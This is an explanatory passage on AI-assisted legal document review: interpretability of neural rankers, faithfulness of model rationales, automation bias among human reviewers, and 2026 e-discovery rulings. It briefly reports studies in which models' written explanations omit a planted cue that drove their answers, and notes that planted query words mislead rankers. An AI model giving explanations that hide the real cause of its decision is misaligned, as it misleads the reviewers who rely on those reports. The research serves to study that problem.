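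A relevance judgment can also depend on the wording of the instructions. In *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) varied three words in a sentence telling Llama 3.1 8B what kind of search assistant it was. With unflattering descriptions such as "clumsy", ranking quality ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the exact words. The effect ran from the description through the instruction to the last position, and replacing activations at the query or document barely changed it. Flattering descriptions gave steadier results, and vendors are unlikely to use unflattering ones. Still, a rationale about Ruth's stopping distances would not mention the wording of a sentence the model receives with every document.

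### A learned version of a keyword formula

BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, ranks documents by the query's words. For a query q and a document d, the score is

Σ IDF(t) × TF(t,d) × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [TF(t,d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| ÷ avgdl)]

The sum runs over each word t in the query. TF is the number of times the word appears in the document, and IDF is higher for words that few documents contain. |d| is the document's length, and avgdl is the average length in the collection. k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula penalizes long documents. With the common settings of k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, one occurrence in a document of average length multiplies the word's IDF by 1, two by 1.38 and ten by 1.96. The multiplier stays below 2.2 however often the word appears.

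For the query "K4 brake defect", the score of Ruth's 44-word email comes entirely from its single "K4". If the van maker's documents average 200 words, that match adds 1.47 times the term's rarity weight, because short documents get a bonus.

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, found something like this formula inside a small neural network, a version of MiniLM trained on web searches. The network is a cross-encoder, which reads the query and document together and outputs a score but cannot write a reason. The researchers made pairs of documents that differed by one added word. For example, they added either "Quebec" again or a related word, "Toronto", to "Quebec is a small city in Canada". They then replaced activations along one route at a time, holding the other components fixed, to see which attention heads passed information about the extra match to which others.

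Thirteen attention heads in the early and middle layers matched words in the query with identical or similar words in the document. Their response levelled off as a word was repeated and changed with document length, as in BM25. Two other heads spread the matches for rare words across the query, which BM25 doesn't do. Four heads in late layers then combined the results into a score. The model stored word rarity mostly along one direction in its table of word representations. When the researchers changed a word's value along that direction, the scores of documents containing the word moved as the BM25 formula predicts.

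To test the whole account, the researchers tried to reproduce the model's scores with a linear formula built from the rarity values and the thirteen heads' matches. The formula's results had a correlation of 0.82 with the real scores, compared with 0.42 for ordinary BM25. Squaring these correlations shows that the formula accounts for about 67% of the variation in the scores and BM25 for about 18%. The remaining 33% may come from components that the researchers didn't examine or from knowledge that the model gained in training. The formula also uses the model's own attention weights, so nobody can calculate a score from the email alone.

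An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25* (Lu, Chen and Eickhoff, 2025), extended the test to 12 other collections and reports a median correlation of 0.84. The researchers refitted the formula's weights on those collections, so the result is evidence that the same components work elsewhere, but it doesn't show that one fixed formula does. They also report that the formula achieved 88.4% of the model's ranking quality, compared with about 70% for a formula fed random numbers.

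A network like this could score Ruth's email somewhat higher for containing "pads" when the query contains "brake". But repeating a query word exactly raised the score more than using a similar word did, which is consistent with the experiments where planted query words misled language models. Lu and colleagues studied only one network, and it is uncertain whether a prompted classifier works the same way.

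Other researchers have looked for word-like units in dense retrievers, which turn each document into a single list of numbers. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts this list into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that these features can serve as a vocabulary for BM25. In medical search, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) uses a language model to describe each feature in words, then tests whether the description predicts which texts will activate the feature. A researcher could then see which of the described features put a study at the top of a ranking.

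### Documents that a retriever favours whatever the query

A dense retriever computes a list of numbers for each document before it receives a query. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, tested whether those numbers predict how likely a document is to count as relevant. They trained a logistic regression on the lists alone to separate documents labelled relevant in one retriever's training data from those used as negative examples. Without a query, the regression should beat chance on new documents only if the documents labelled relevant were a distinctive kind of text. It did much better than chance on several collections, but barely better on one about nutrition and another of scientific claims. Scores derived from three retrievers correlated at 0.49 to 0.69, so the retrievers partly share the preference.

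They then measured how easy each relevant document was to find. For each query it answers, a document scores 1 divided by its rank, or 0 if it falls outside the top 100, and they averaged these scores. If Ruth's email ranked 1st, 4th and 250th for three such queries, it would score (1 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3, or 0.42. Documents with a low preference score were harder to find on most collections. The gap remained when they compared Wikipedia paragraphs matched on features such as length. It was much smaller for BM25, which doesn't learn from relevance labels.

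To put the preference into words, a language model compared 500 pairs of favoured and disfavoured documents and described what distinguished them. A second model then had to sort 250 new documents using only that description. Guessing would get 50% right.

| Collection | Favoured | Disfavoured | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | Comprehensive explanations | Brief fragments and isolated facts | 78% |
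| Answers on question sites | Theory and concepts | Practical steps for a specific task | 74% |
| Web pages | Clean, objective, educational text | Disjointed, badly formatted or commercial text | 69% |
| Scientific abstracts | Health and behaviour, with headed sections | Technical and mathematical work in one paragraph | 59% |

Valentini and colleagues trace this to how people build training data. In one collection, for example, annotators wrote their queries from the opening words of Wikipedia articles, so introductions were more likely to be labeled relevant. In a separate experiment, they attached a meaningless marker to most of the relevant training documents, and the retrievers trained on them had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the marker. This is good evidence that a retriever can learn such a preference and that the preference can do harm. For the existing retrievers,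 they found an association but did not prove the cause.

Ruth's email is short, practical and hard to follow without context, so a dense retriever would probably rank it low. If the van maker used one to choose what its language model reads, the email might never reach the model, and there would be no rationale. The study doesn't show that prompted classifiers have the same preference. If they do, a rationale is unlikely to mention it, because it describes one document and the preference only becomes visible across thousands.

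### Checking a rationale against the internals

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025) check whether the concepts in a written rationale influenced the model's decision. A helper model lists the concepts that the rationale names. For each concept, the researchers compute a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. They then remove increasing amounts of that direction while the model classifies the text, and test whether the probability of its chosen label changes. The faithfulness score is the share of named concepts for which it does. This method avoids the mangled sentences that deleting words produces, although the altered activations may also be unnatural.

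One of their tasks was classifying legal text, which is closer to document review than most work of this kind:

| Model | Texts classified correctly | Named concepts that mattered, correct decisions | Named concepts that mattered, wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40% | 59% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 58% | 53% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 83% | 95% | 84% |

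For the Gemma models, a little over half of the named concepts had a detectable influence even when the decision was right. But the score ignores omissions, so a rationale that names one minor influence and leaves out the decisive one gets 100%. As in *Walk the Talk?*, the test covers only the concepts on a list, but this one also needs labelled texts for each concept.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. Three small models then chose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why, they mentioned the expert in only 0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of their explanations. The explanations therefore left out a major cause, but the result doesn't show whether the models drew on the expert's opinion while writing them or made up a reason from the answer alone.

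Eftekharizadeh tested for a connection between the answering and explaining stages by putting activations from the first into the second. This moved the output by 0.194, but activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the disturbance itself. In another test, a direction identified the expert's choice almost perfectly, and editing it changed the output in one model. However, a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% as much change. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the edits compared there differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the connection is "not established", though the tests do not rule it out.

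Tools that translate activations directly into words also produce rationales that need checking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description of a model "deciding to soften bad news" can be highly plausible and still unfaithful, and that someone has to test its predictions by intervening in the model.

### In a dispute over one email

Evidence from inside the model could reveal some things that editing the text can't. It could show whether the model detected a braking problem and still output "no", or whether a bias toward polished documents lowered the email's score before the request affected it. The difference would matter to the drivers because a problem in the final answer might be fixed by moving a cut-off, while a bias against short practical messages would mean searching again for all such messages.

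Access to the model's activations is a bigger obstacle than cost. A company that rents its model usually doesn't have that access, and neither does its opponent. Experiments on an open 8-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about a different, larger one. Trying all 1,024 heads on one pair of emails takes 1,026 runs, or about $2 at the earlier price, though *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that tracing long written reasoning is much more expensive.

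The published findings are also mostly averages, and an account that fits 100 pairs of passages may not fit Ruth's email. The engineer can run the replacement on her email alone, but the result depends on which email it is compared with. The van maker's expert might choose the version about starting, and the drivers' expert a message about lunch. Both could work properly and still find different components, because each comparison tests a different difference between the emails. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that results also vary with the measure and the size of the part replaced.

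A judge can read a keyword query and see what it excludes, but most lawyers would not understand a finding such as "Head 4 in layer 15 had a large effect" and would need an expert to tell them whether the controls were good enough. If the van maker had used an open model and kept the exact version, the two sides could at least agree on the comparison emails and controls before anyone ran the test.

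## Experiments on reviewers who read the explanations

Few people in a lawsuit will examine a model's internals, but a contract lawyer may read hundreds of its rationales in a week. Suppose the van maker's tool rejects Ruth's email as "a routine message about the timing of an order", and a reviewer has to confirm or overrule that decision. The reviewer might notice that the rationale omits the stopping distances, or she might read the email with the rationale in mind, see a message about an order and agree.

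Lawyers rely on this kind of check. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), a law firm's advice on using AI to find legally protected documents, treats human review of the model's classifications as part of the supervising attorney's responsibility. The check protects the client only if reviewers catch mistakes, which they could miss because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

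### The expert's second look

In the Redgrave study, the expert took a second look at 151 documents that he had marked not responsive in his blind reading but that aiR Review had marked responsive. After seeing aiR's rationales and citations, he changed ten to responsive and six to borderline.

Keeling reads this as the model catching documents that a person had missed. He also points out that the expert usually stood by his first decision, so he wasn't simply deferring to the software. Without a second expert, as Cameron objected, nobody can tell correction from persuasion. The two readings have different implications for the expert's original recall:

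| How to treat the changes | Relevant documents in the sample | Expert's original recall | aiR's recall | aiR's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten were mistakes | 73 | 100% | 88% | 29% |
| Five were corrections | 78 | 94% | 88% | 31% |
| All ten were corrections | 83 | 88% | 89% | 33% |
| All ten were corrections, and the six borderline documents are relevant too | 89 | 82% | 90% | 36% |

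The 100% in the first row is correct only if the expert missed nothing else. aiR's recall hardly changes, so Cameron's remark that an 88% system had an 88% marker weakens the headline result less than it might seem to. The design also guaranteed that any change would favour aiR, because the expert reconsidered only documents that aiR had accepted, and so could add only those to the relevant set.

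Cameron calls the expert's 12% miss rate a minimum. That is right if the ten changes were corrections, because nobody rechecked the other 767 documents, which neither the expert nor aiR had marked relevant. If 1% of them were relevant, the expert's original recall would fall to about 80%. But if the ten changes were mistakes prompted by the model, his miss rate could be lower than 12%.

Some of the changes may also have occurred because people change their minds when they read something twice. The state archivist in Cormack and Grossman's collection of earlier research had a recall of 75% to 89% when one of his readings was measured against the other. If the Redgrave expert were equally consistent and marked 73 documents relevant again on a second reading of the full sample, 8 to 18 of them would be documents he had not marked relevant the first time, even without a model's help. The comparison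 is rough because he reread only 151 documents, but ten changes would not be surprising. If he had reread some of the documents without the model's reasons, the experiment would have shown how many changes to expect from rereading alone.

By his own argument, Cameron overstates the result when he says that the study showed automation bias in real conditions. Even if all 16 of the expert's changes were mistakes, he kept his original decision on the other 135 of the 151 documents (89%), despite being shown a fluent argument against it.

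However, he had already judged every document before he saw a rationale. A reviewer who sees the rationale first has no earlier decision to defend. The order matters because, according to Cameron, the Redgrave paper suggests showing reviewers the model's reasoning in practice.

### An experiment that could separate correction from persuasion

Cameron proposes running the test in both directions, with an independent expert above the first. For the van maker, this would mean choosing documents that the tool had rightly accepted, wrongly accepted, rightly rejected and wrongly rejected. Experts who had not seen the tool's output would settle the correct answers. The researchers would then randomly assign reviewers to four groups:

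| What the reviewer sees with the document | What the group adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How often people get it right unaided |
| The tool's decision | Whether people follow a bare label |
| The decision and quotations | Whether pointing to the text helps |
| The decision and a written rationale | Whether an argument helps or misleads |

The results that matter are the share of the tool's mistakes that reviewers catch and the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. Rationales are helping reviewers to judge if those who see them approve more correct decisions and fewer wrong ones than reviewers without them. If they approve more of both, the rationales are making them more inclined to agree with the tool.

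Wrongly rejected documents are hard to collect because they are rare. With an elusion of 1.1%, finding 100 of them would mean reading about 9,000 discarded documents. Researchers could instead use a collection that people have already read in full, or plant mistakes. Planting takes much less work, but people may find planted mistakes easier or harder to spot than a model's real ones.

### Checking answers against an article

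Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with planted mistakes. They recruited 162 people online to check facts, such as a study's location or main finding, that a model had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. A model wrote the wrong answers to be plausible, and one of the researchers checked that they matched the correct ones in format and detail.

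One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer according to the BM25 keyword formula. The last group saw a language model's explanation of the answer and could not open the article. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

| What people could read | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
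|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 46 seconds | 86% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 84% | 81% |
| The model's explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 98% | 41% |

The 41% can be derived from the explanation group's acceptance rate and accuracy. Per 100 answers, 30 were wrong, and the group accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly. If they caught d of the wrong answers, they accepted 30 − d wrong ones and therefore 56.5 + d right ones. Their correct judgements were the d wrong answers they caught plus the 56.5 + d right answers they accepted, so 56.5 + 2d = 80.8. That makes d about 12.2, or 41% of 30.

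The differences in overall accuracy were too small to rule out chance, and all three groups were about equally confident. A company that measured only speed, accuracy and confidence would probably choose the explanations, even though people who read them missed most of the mistakes. Those people also trusted the AI that produced the answers more than the other groups did, but they trusted the explanations no more than the others trusted the article or the paragraphs.

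Explanations look even better when mistakes are rare. If each group kept the same rates, the explanation group would have the highest overall accuracy whenever fewer than about 18% of the answers were wrong. Suppose reviewers checked the van maker's 8,800 discarded documents, 100 of which are relevant, and performed as these participants did:

| What the reviewers read | Relevant documents rescued | Irrelevant documents wrongly brought back | Total errors left |
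|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 74 | about 800 | about 820 |
| The model's explanation | 41 | about 170 | about 230 |

Reviewers with explanations would make far fewer errors in total but recover 33 fewer of the documents the drivers want. These numbers are not a forecast for a legal review, but they show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of a human check.

The experiment probably exaggerates the harm a rationale would do in a legal review. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted the model to justify the answer. Even so, the model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A lawyer can also open the document, and has more at stake than someone earning $12 an hour for a study. But a tool's rationale for its own decision usually justifies that decision too, and a lawyer in a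 hurry may not open the document.

The explanations did the most harm on answers that combined information from several places, such as a list of threats to an animal. People with the whole article were the most accurate on these. On simple facts, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. This comparison was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result is unsurprising. Judging whether an email shows "reckless disregard" of drug rules is more like listing the threats to an animal than finding a location.

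### Links that most people didn't open

People may also fail to check evidence they do have. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from an invented chatbot. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to web pages, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
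|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Agreement with wrong answers is so high because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the changes in agreement matter more than its level. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the links removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

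When people had links, they clicked one in only 22% to 28% of cases. Some participants said an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links, so a citation can reassure people who never look at it. A company could record whether its reviewers open the cited passage before they approve a decision. Opening a passage wouldn't prove that a reviewer had read it carefully, but one who approved 300 decisions and opened only four passages clearly wasn't checking most of the citations.

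Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. People agreed less with wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This is a benefit of showing reasons, but only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction. The rationale for rejecting Ruth's email does not contain one, so a reviewer would have to compare it with the email to find the error.

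*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 68 people checked facts. They were more likely to take the model's advice when its wording expressed certainty, and less likely when it expressed doubt. Reviewers might therefore approve "This is clearly a scheduling message" more often than "this appears to be a scheduling message", even with no more evidence behind it.

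### Assessors who see the model's answer

Professional assessors also agree with a model more when they can see its answer. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied judgements of whether a cited passage supports a sentence fully, partly or not at all. This is close to what a lawyer does when checking a rationale against its citation. NIST's assessors judged 6,742 sentence-passage pairs unaided, and another 4,165 while they could see GPT-4o's label, which came without reasons.

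The assessors agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of the pairs they judged without seeing its label and 72% of the pairs they judged with it. The two sets of pairs came from different topics, so some of the increase may have nothing to do with the labels. Most of the increase came from cases near the middle of the scale. The largest disagreements, in which GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose none, were about as common with the label (6.3%) as without it (5.9%). This suggests that assessors tended to follow the labels on close calls but were still willing to reject what they saw as obvious mistakes.

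An independent judge then reassessed 537 of the disagreements from scratch. Among pairs where the assessor had seen the label and overruled it, the judge agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time and with the assessor 37%. People who overrule a model are therefore sometimes wrong. Some assessors had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and quoting that text alongside the label might have helped them find it.

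However, the independent judge saw no cases where the assessor and GPT-4o agreed. If the assessor accepted a wrong label from the model, the pair counted as an agreement and the judge never checked it. About 3,000 of the 4,165 pairs were agreements, and nobody knows how many of them were wrong. The Redgrave expert also rechecked only disagreements. That is a sensible use of an expert's time, but a study of automation bias also has to sample the cases where the person and the model agree.

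In the same year's track, having a model help assessors judge relevance did not bring the results any closer to those of unaided assessors. This comparison used correlations between rankings of search systems, which can stay much the same even when many judgements of individual documents change.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) offers more direct evidence that suggestions influence people. Crowdworkers saw a language model's suggestions while doing a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, and their answers stayed close to those suggestions, an effect called anchoring. Relevance is often ambiguous too, so the same may happen when people judge documents, but the study did not test specialists, who may be more willing to disagree with the model.

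Two studies closer to document review are more encouraging, but neither answers the question about mistakes. In *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021), people identified relevant search results faster and more accurately when a short explanation accompanied the usual snippet. The researchers had prepared the results and relevance judgements by hand, so the experiment shows what good explanations can do. Even so, in one case most people chose a non-relevant document when they saw the explanations and the relevant one when they didn't.

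*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) reports a pilot in which three experts choosing studies for a literature review worked with highlighted passages and written rationales. They agreed with the system 91% of the time and rated 95% of the explanations for excluded passages as clear or highly clear. The average time per article fell from 20 minutes to under one. The experts could have reached 91% agreement by checking every exclusion carefully or by approving whatever was on the screen. The time saved could likewise have come from finding the right passage quickly or from not reading the rest of the article.

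### Reviewers of government records

Archivists had a version of this problem before language models could write explanations. Government records often contain confidential information that someone must find before an archive releases the records. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (2019) describes a system in which a classifier labels documents in batches and learns from the reviewer's decisions as the review proceeds. The reviewer still decides, so the system's value depends on how its predictions affect the reviewer.

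*How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) reports a user study of how a classifier's accuracy and its confidence in each prediction affected the number of documents that reviewers correctly judged to be sensitive. Tests of rationales could usefully vary accuracy too. A rationale that helps people using an excellent tool may mislead people using a mediocre one, because more of the rationales they read will support wrong decisions.

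The same question arose in the United States over the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold some internal discussions that precede a decision. *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020) tested classifiers for finding such material and suggested highlighting the passages that needed the most careful reading. It treats accuracy as less important than whether the classifier helps real reviewers apply an ambiguous law, and proposes a user study like McDonald's to test this.

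*SARA* (2024) lists several later methods for helping these reviewers, including one that looks for groups of related documents so that people can work more efficiently. It also notes that five of the studies used the same collection of 3,801 government documents. A collection with known answers would be a good starting point for an experiment on written reasons, since researchers could deliberately include the model's mistakes and know which ones reviewers had missed.

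Highlighting may lead people to stop reading the rest of the document. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which excerpts helped people extract information faster but also made them more likely to miss some of it. A government reviewer who misses a paragraph could publish an informant's name.

### Quotations and claims about a whole document

Whether a reason saves work depends on how much a reviewer has to read to check it. If the tool marks a 40-page test report relevant and quotes a sentence about worn pads from page 31, she can turn to that page and read the few sentences around the quotation. If they do report a worn pad, she can accept the document without reading the other 39 pages.

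The reviewer still has to work out what the quoted sentence means. According to Maura Grossman, as Cameron reports, a citation shows that the model found the right document, but not that it interpreted it correctly. In Ruth's case, the tool could accurately quote "hold the March order until I've had the pads tested" in support of two opposite decisions. One rationale might call it evidence of a suspected fault, and another might call it a routine change to an order. The quotation would still help the reviewer, because she could read the words that matter and disagree with the rationale.

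A claim about the whole document is harder to check. If the tool rejects the 40-page report because it "contains no report of a defect", the reviewer has to read all 40 pages to confirm that, although a single sentence could disprove it. The rationale therefore saves no time unless the reviewer trusts it. Searching the report for "brake" and "defect" wouldn't be enough, as Ruth's email shows.

This limits what we can learn about discarded documents from the Redgrave expert's second look. He looked again at 151 documents, all of which aiR had marked relevant, so it had passages to show him. The opposite test would use the nine documents in the sample that he had marked relevant and aiR had rejected. For those, aiR would usually have given a rationale without citations, which he might have found harder to check or easier to dismiss, but nine documents would be far too few to measure either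 effect.

Tools could make rejections easier to check by showing the strongest evidence against them. aiR Review already writes a counterargument for each decision. Irons and colleagues note that giving people the case for and against a claim has shown promise in other experiments and may reduce overreliance without eliminating it. For Ruth's email, "the request to test the pads could suggest a braking problem" would be more useful than another assurance that the message is routine.

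Another option is to show the reviewer a few passages and no verdict, which worked best for catching wrong answers in the experiment with the animal articles. But the reviewers also rejected 16% of the right answers, so the van maker would have to pay people to reread many irrelevant documents. This option also needs a way to choose the passages. The keyword formula in that experiment would find few matching words in a long thread where Ruth never writes "brake". A language model could choose them, but if it failed to connect stopping distances with brakes when it rejected the thread, it may well leave out the sentences about stopping distances.

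## Court records: which reasons were given, demanded and tested

Some companies now use human reviewers only for spot checks. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust suit by people who paid for LinkedIn Premium, the company let aiR Review make the final decision on 204,444 documents. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, of the federal court for Northern California, ruled on that arrangement on June 30, 2026.

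### What LinkedIn disclosed

A court order on electronic documents already required both sides to disclose any use of technology-assisted review to filter out non-responsive material. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, LinkedIn handed over 25 search strings on May 15 and said that it would run aiR on the documents they matched. The plaintiffs asked for more detail eight days later. LinkedIn answered that it had used no training documents, that the tool's decisions on responsiveness would be final, and that people would check samples from each category of result.

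The plaintiffs then asked the judge to stop the keyword filtering and to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of 19 employees. They also wanted LinkedIn to disclose estimates of elusion (the share of discarded documents that are relevant), the tool's error rate and the number of people checking the results. Beeler denied all of these requests.

Her reasons on the filtering were mostly about cost. Two employees' files came to about 800 gigabytes, and LinkedIn would have had to process and store several terabytes for all 19. The plaintiffs had also objected to filtering in general, without showing that any particular string was too narrow. But she told the parties to discuss the strings, and according to eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs could return to court if they thought changes were warranted and LinkedIn would not agree.

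On the performance figures, she held that LinkedIn had already disclosed more than the existing order required, and that anything further would be "discovery on discovery", meaning an inquiry into how the other side searched rather than into the facts of the case. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) explains that, under the rule she applied, courts disfavour such inquiries and allow them only when the party asking can show a "specific deficiency" rather than "mere speculation". The plaintiffs had pointed to the sheer number of documents, which she did not think was enough.

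Andrew Peck, the judge who told lawyers in 2009 to ask the people who wrote the documents about their vocabulary, has since retired. He and a colleague describe *Schulte* as the first federal decision to accept generative AI as the final decision-maker. "Accept" may be too strong, because nobody challenged the use of the tool, as their own firm's summary notes (DLA Piper, 2026). Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* and treat the lack of a challenge as a sign that litigants are getting used to the practice. The order doesn't bind other courts, and it is weak evidence of what a judge would do if somebody objected.

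The plaintiffs didn't demand the written rationales either. aiR normally writes one for each document, so LinkedIn presumably had some 200,000 of them. Berman and colleagues consider it an open question whether a court would order a company to hand over such rationales. The model's reasons for its decisions played no part in the first US ruling on this kind of review.

### Showing a gap without the documents

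ComplexDiscovery points out that measuring elusion takes data that only the producing side holds. Under the ruling, the plaintiffs must therefore show that something is missing before they can see the figures they need to work out how much.

The drivers' lawyers have some ways to find specific deficiencies in what they receive. They can compare it with documents from other sources, look for employees whose files seem thin, and look for threads with messages missing. Suppose the van maker hands over Tom's reply, "Fine, the March order's on hold", but not the email from Ruth that he was answering. The lawyers can then cite the missing email as a very specific deficiency.

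But Tom's reply sounds even more like routine purchasing than Ruth's email does. A tool that rejects hers will probably reject his too, leaving the drivers with no sign that anything is missing. Beeler's test therefore works fairly well for scattered mistakes, which tend to leave half of a conversation behind. It works badly for consistent ones, because a tool that rejects every short message from the test engineers also removes the signs that those messages existed.

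The figures might not have settled the matter even if LinkedIn had disclosed them, because a sample from aiR's categories excludes the documents that the search strings had already removed. Judge Illman's order in *Tremblay*, from the same district two years earlier, avoided this problem by requiring recall across the whole process.

Defenders of the ruling reply that courts never demanded such figures from human reviewers. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that the required showing is the same whatever technology a party uses. History supports this argument, since lawyers seldom questioned manual review. Demanding figures only when a model is used would also push companies towards manual review, which may be the worse method. The human team in the opioid study missed more than a third of the relevant documents.

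This is a good argument for treating both methods alike, but it doesn't justify leaving both unmeasured. LinkedIn's reviewers were already reading samples, so reporting the results would probably have taken little extra work. A badly worded prompt also affects every document, whereas 24 people will misunderstand an instruction in somewhat different ways. A lawyer still has to sign the company's response, certifying that it rests on a reasonable inquiry. ComplexDiscovery argues that when nobody reads most of the documents, that inquiry consists of the prompt, the sampling and the records of both.

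The strongest point against disclosure is that a figure on its own can mislead. The human team in the Redgrave study scored 100% recall on its own check, and an opponent given only that number would have been worse off than one given nothing. An elusion figure is useful only with a description of which documents the sample came from and who judged them.

Two days later, another judge in the same district took a different approach in *FTC v. Uber*. The Federal Trade Commission had objected to the range of documents it was getting. According to Berman and colleagues, the court ordered Uber to produce a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive. Such a sample is better than a figure in one respect, because the FTC's lawyers could read the rejected documents and see how Uber had interpreted the request. The approach doesn't apply directly to a prompted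 classifier, which has no training documents. The nearest equivalents would be the documents the lawyers used to test their prompt, or a random sample of what the model discarded.

### An agreement to disclose almost everything

On July 7, 2026, a week after Beeler signed her order, Judge Illman approved a very different arrangement in *James v. Cerebras*. The parties had negotiated it themselves. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* lists the main terms. A party that uses AI to decide responsiveness must disclose:

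- the name and version of each model, and where it runs
- how the party chose the documents to give it, including any keyword filtering
- which kinds of document it kept from the model, such as images or spreadsheets, and how it reviewed those
- every prompt, template and setting, with any later change marked up and sent to the other side within three business days
- the results of a check on the documents the model rejected

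These terms would help the drivers a good deal. If the van maker's lawyers changed "report or suspect a defect" to "report a defect" halfway through the review, the drivers would see the deleted words within days. Because they would know the model, its version and the full prompt, they could also write emails in Ruth's style and see how the model judges them, a test that no keyword list or expert's report allows. Their copy of the setup might not behave exactly like the van maker's, since the answers vary between runs and a vendor may add steps of its own. But if it rejected 18 out of 20 such emails, they could show a judge more than speculation.

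Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) asks why anyone would volunteer for this. One reason may be that such terms apply to both sides, so each gives up some secrecy to see some of the other's review. The difference between the two cases has little to do with the technology. LinkedIn's opponents had an older agreement that required parties to disclose that they used software but not much else, and the judge held them to it.

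### What a 3% limit permits

The check in *James v. Cerebras* uses a random sample of the rejected documents, large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The formula used for the *Tremblay* samples gives 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02², or 2,401 documents. Reviewers working at the pace of those in the opioid study would need 60 to 80 hours to read them. The parties expect elusion to be no higher than 3%.

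A review can meet this target and still miss a third of the relevant documents. Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents, of which 7,300 are relevant, the same richness as in the opioid sample. The company produces 20,000 and discards 80,000. At 3% elusion, 2,400 of the discarded documents are relevant, so the review found the other 4,900 and its recall is 67%.

The lowest recall that passes is

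1 − (0.03 × documents discarded ÷ relevant documents)

and it depends heavily on how common relevant documents are:

| Relevant documents in 100,000 | Relevant documents the company may miss if it discards 80,000 | Lowest recall that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,400 | 88% |
| 7,300 | 2,400 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 2,400 | 52% |
| 2,000 | All 2,000 | 0% |

In the last row the company could pass without producing anything, since elusion would then be only 2%. The human team in the opioid study would have passed too, with 2.95% elusion and 64% recall.

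The sample was large enough, but the parties set their target for elusion instead of recall. With true elusion of 3%, a sample of 2,401 would usually give an estimate between about 2.3% and 3.7%. If the 4,900 relevant documents in the production are a firm count, that range corresponds to a recall of about 62% to 73%, which is precise enough for the parties to argue about whether recall was adequate. To guarantee 80% recall in the same collection, the elusion limit would have to be about 1.8%. If the collection held only 2,000 relevant documents, the limit would have to be 0.5%.

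The requesting side can estimate recall itself if it knows how many documents the other side discarded. It can sample the 20,000 documents it receives to estimate how many are relevant, and use the elusion rate to estimate how many relevant documents the other side discarded. This recall estimate would still leave out anything the keyword filter removed before the model ran.

### Are prompts the lawyers' private work?

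US law generally protects what lawyers write in preparing a case, so that opponents can't benefit from their thinking. This protection usually covers the instructions that lawyers give to human reviewers, and Berman and colleagues advise clients to label their prompts as protected too. eDiscovery Today reported with surprise that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* had agreed to exchange their prompts. Because they agreed, no court had to decide whether the protection applies to prompts.

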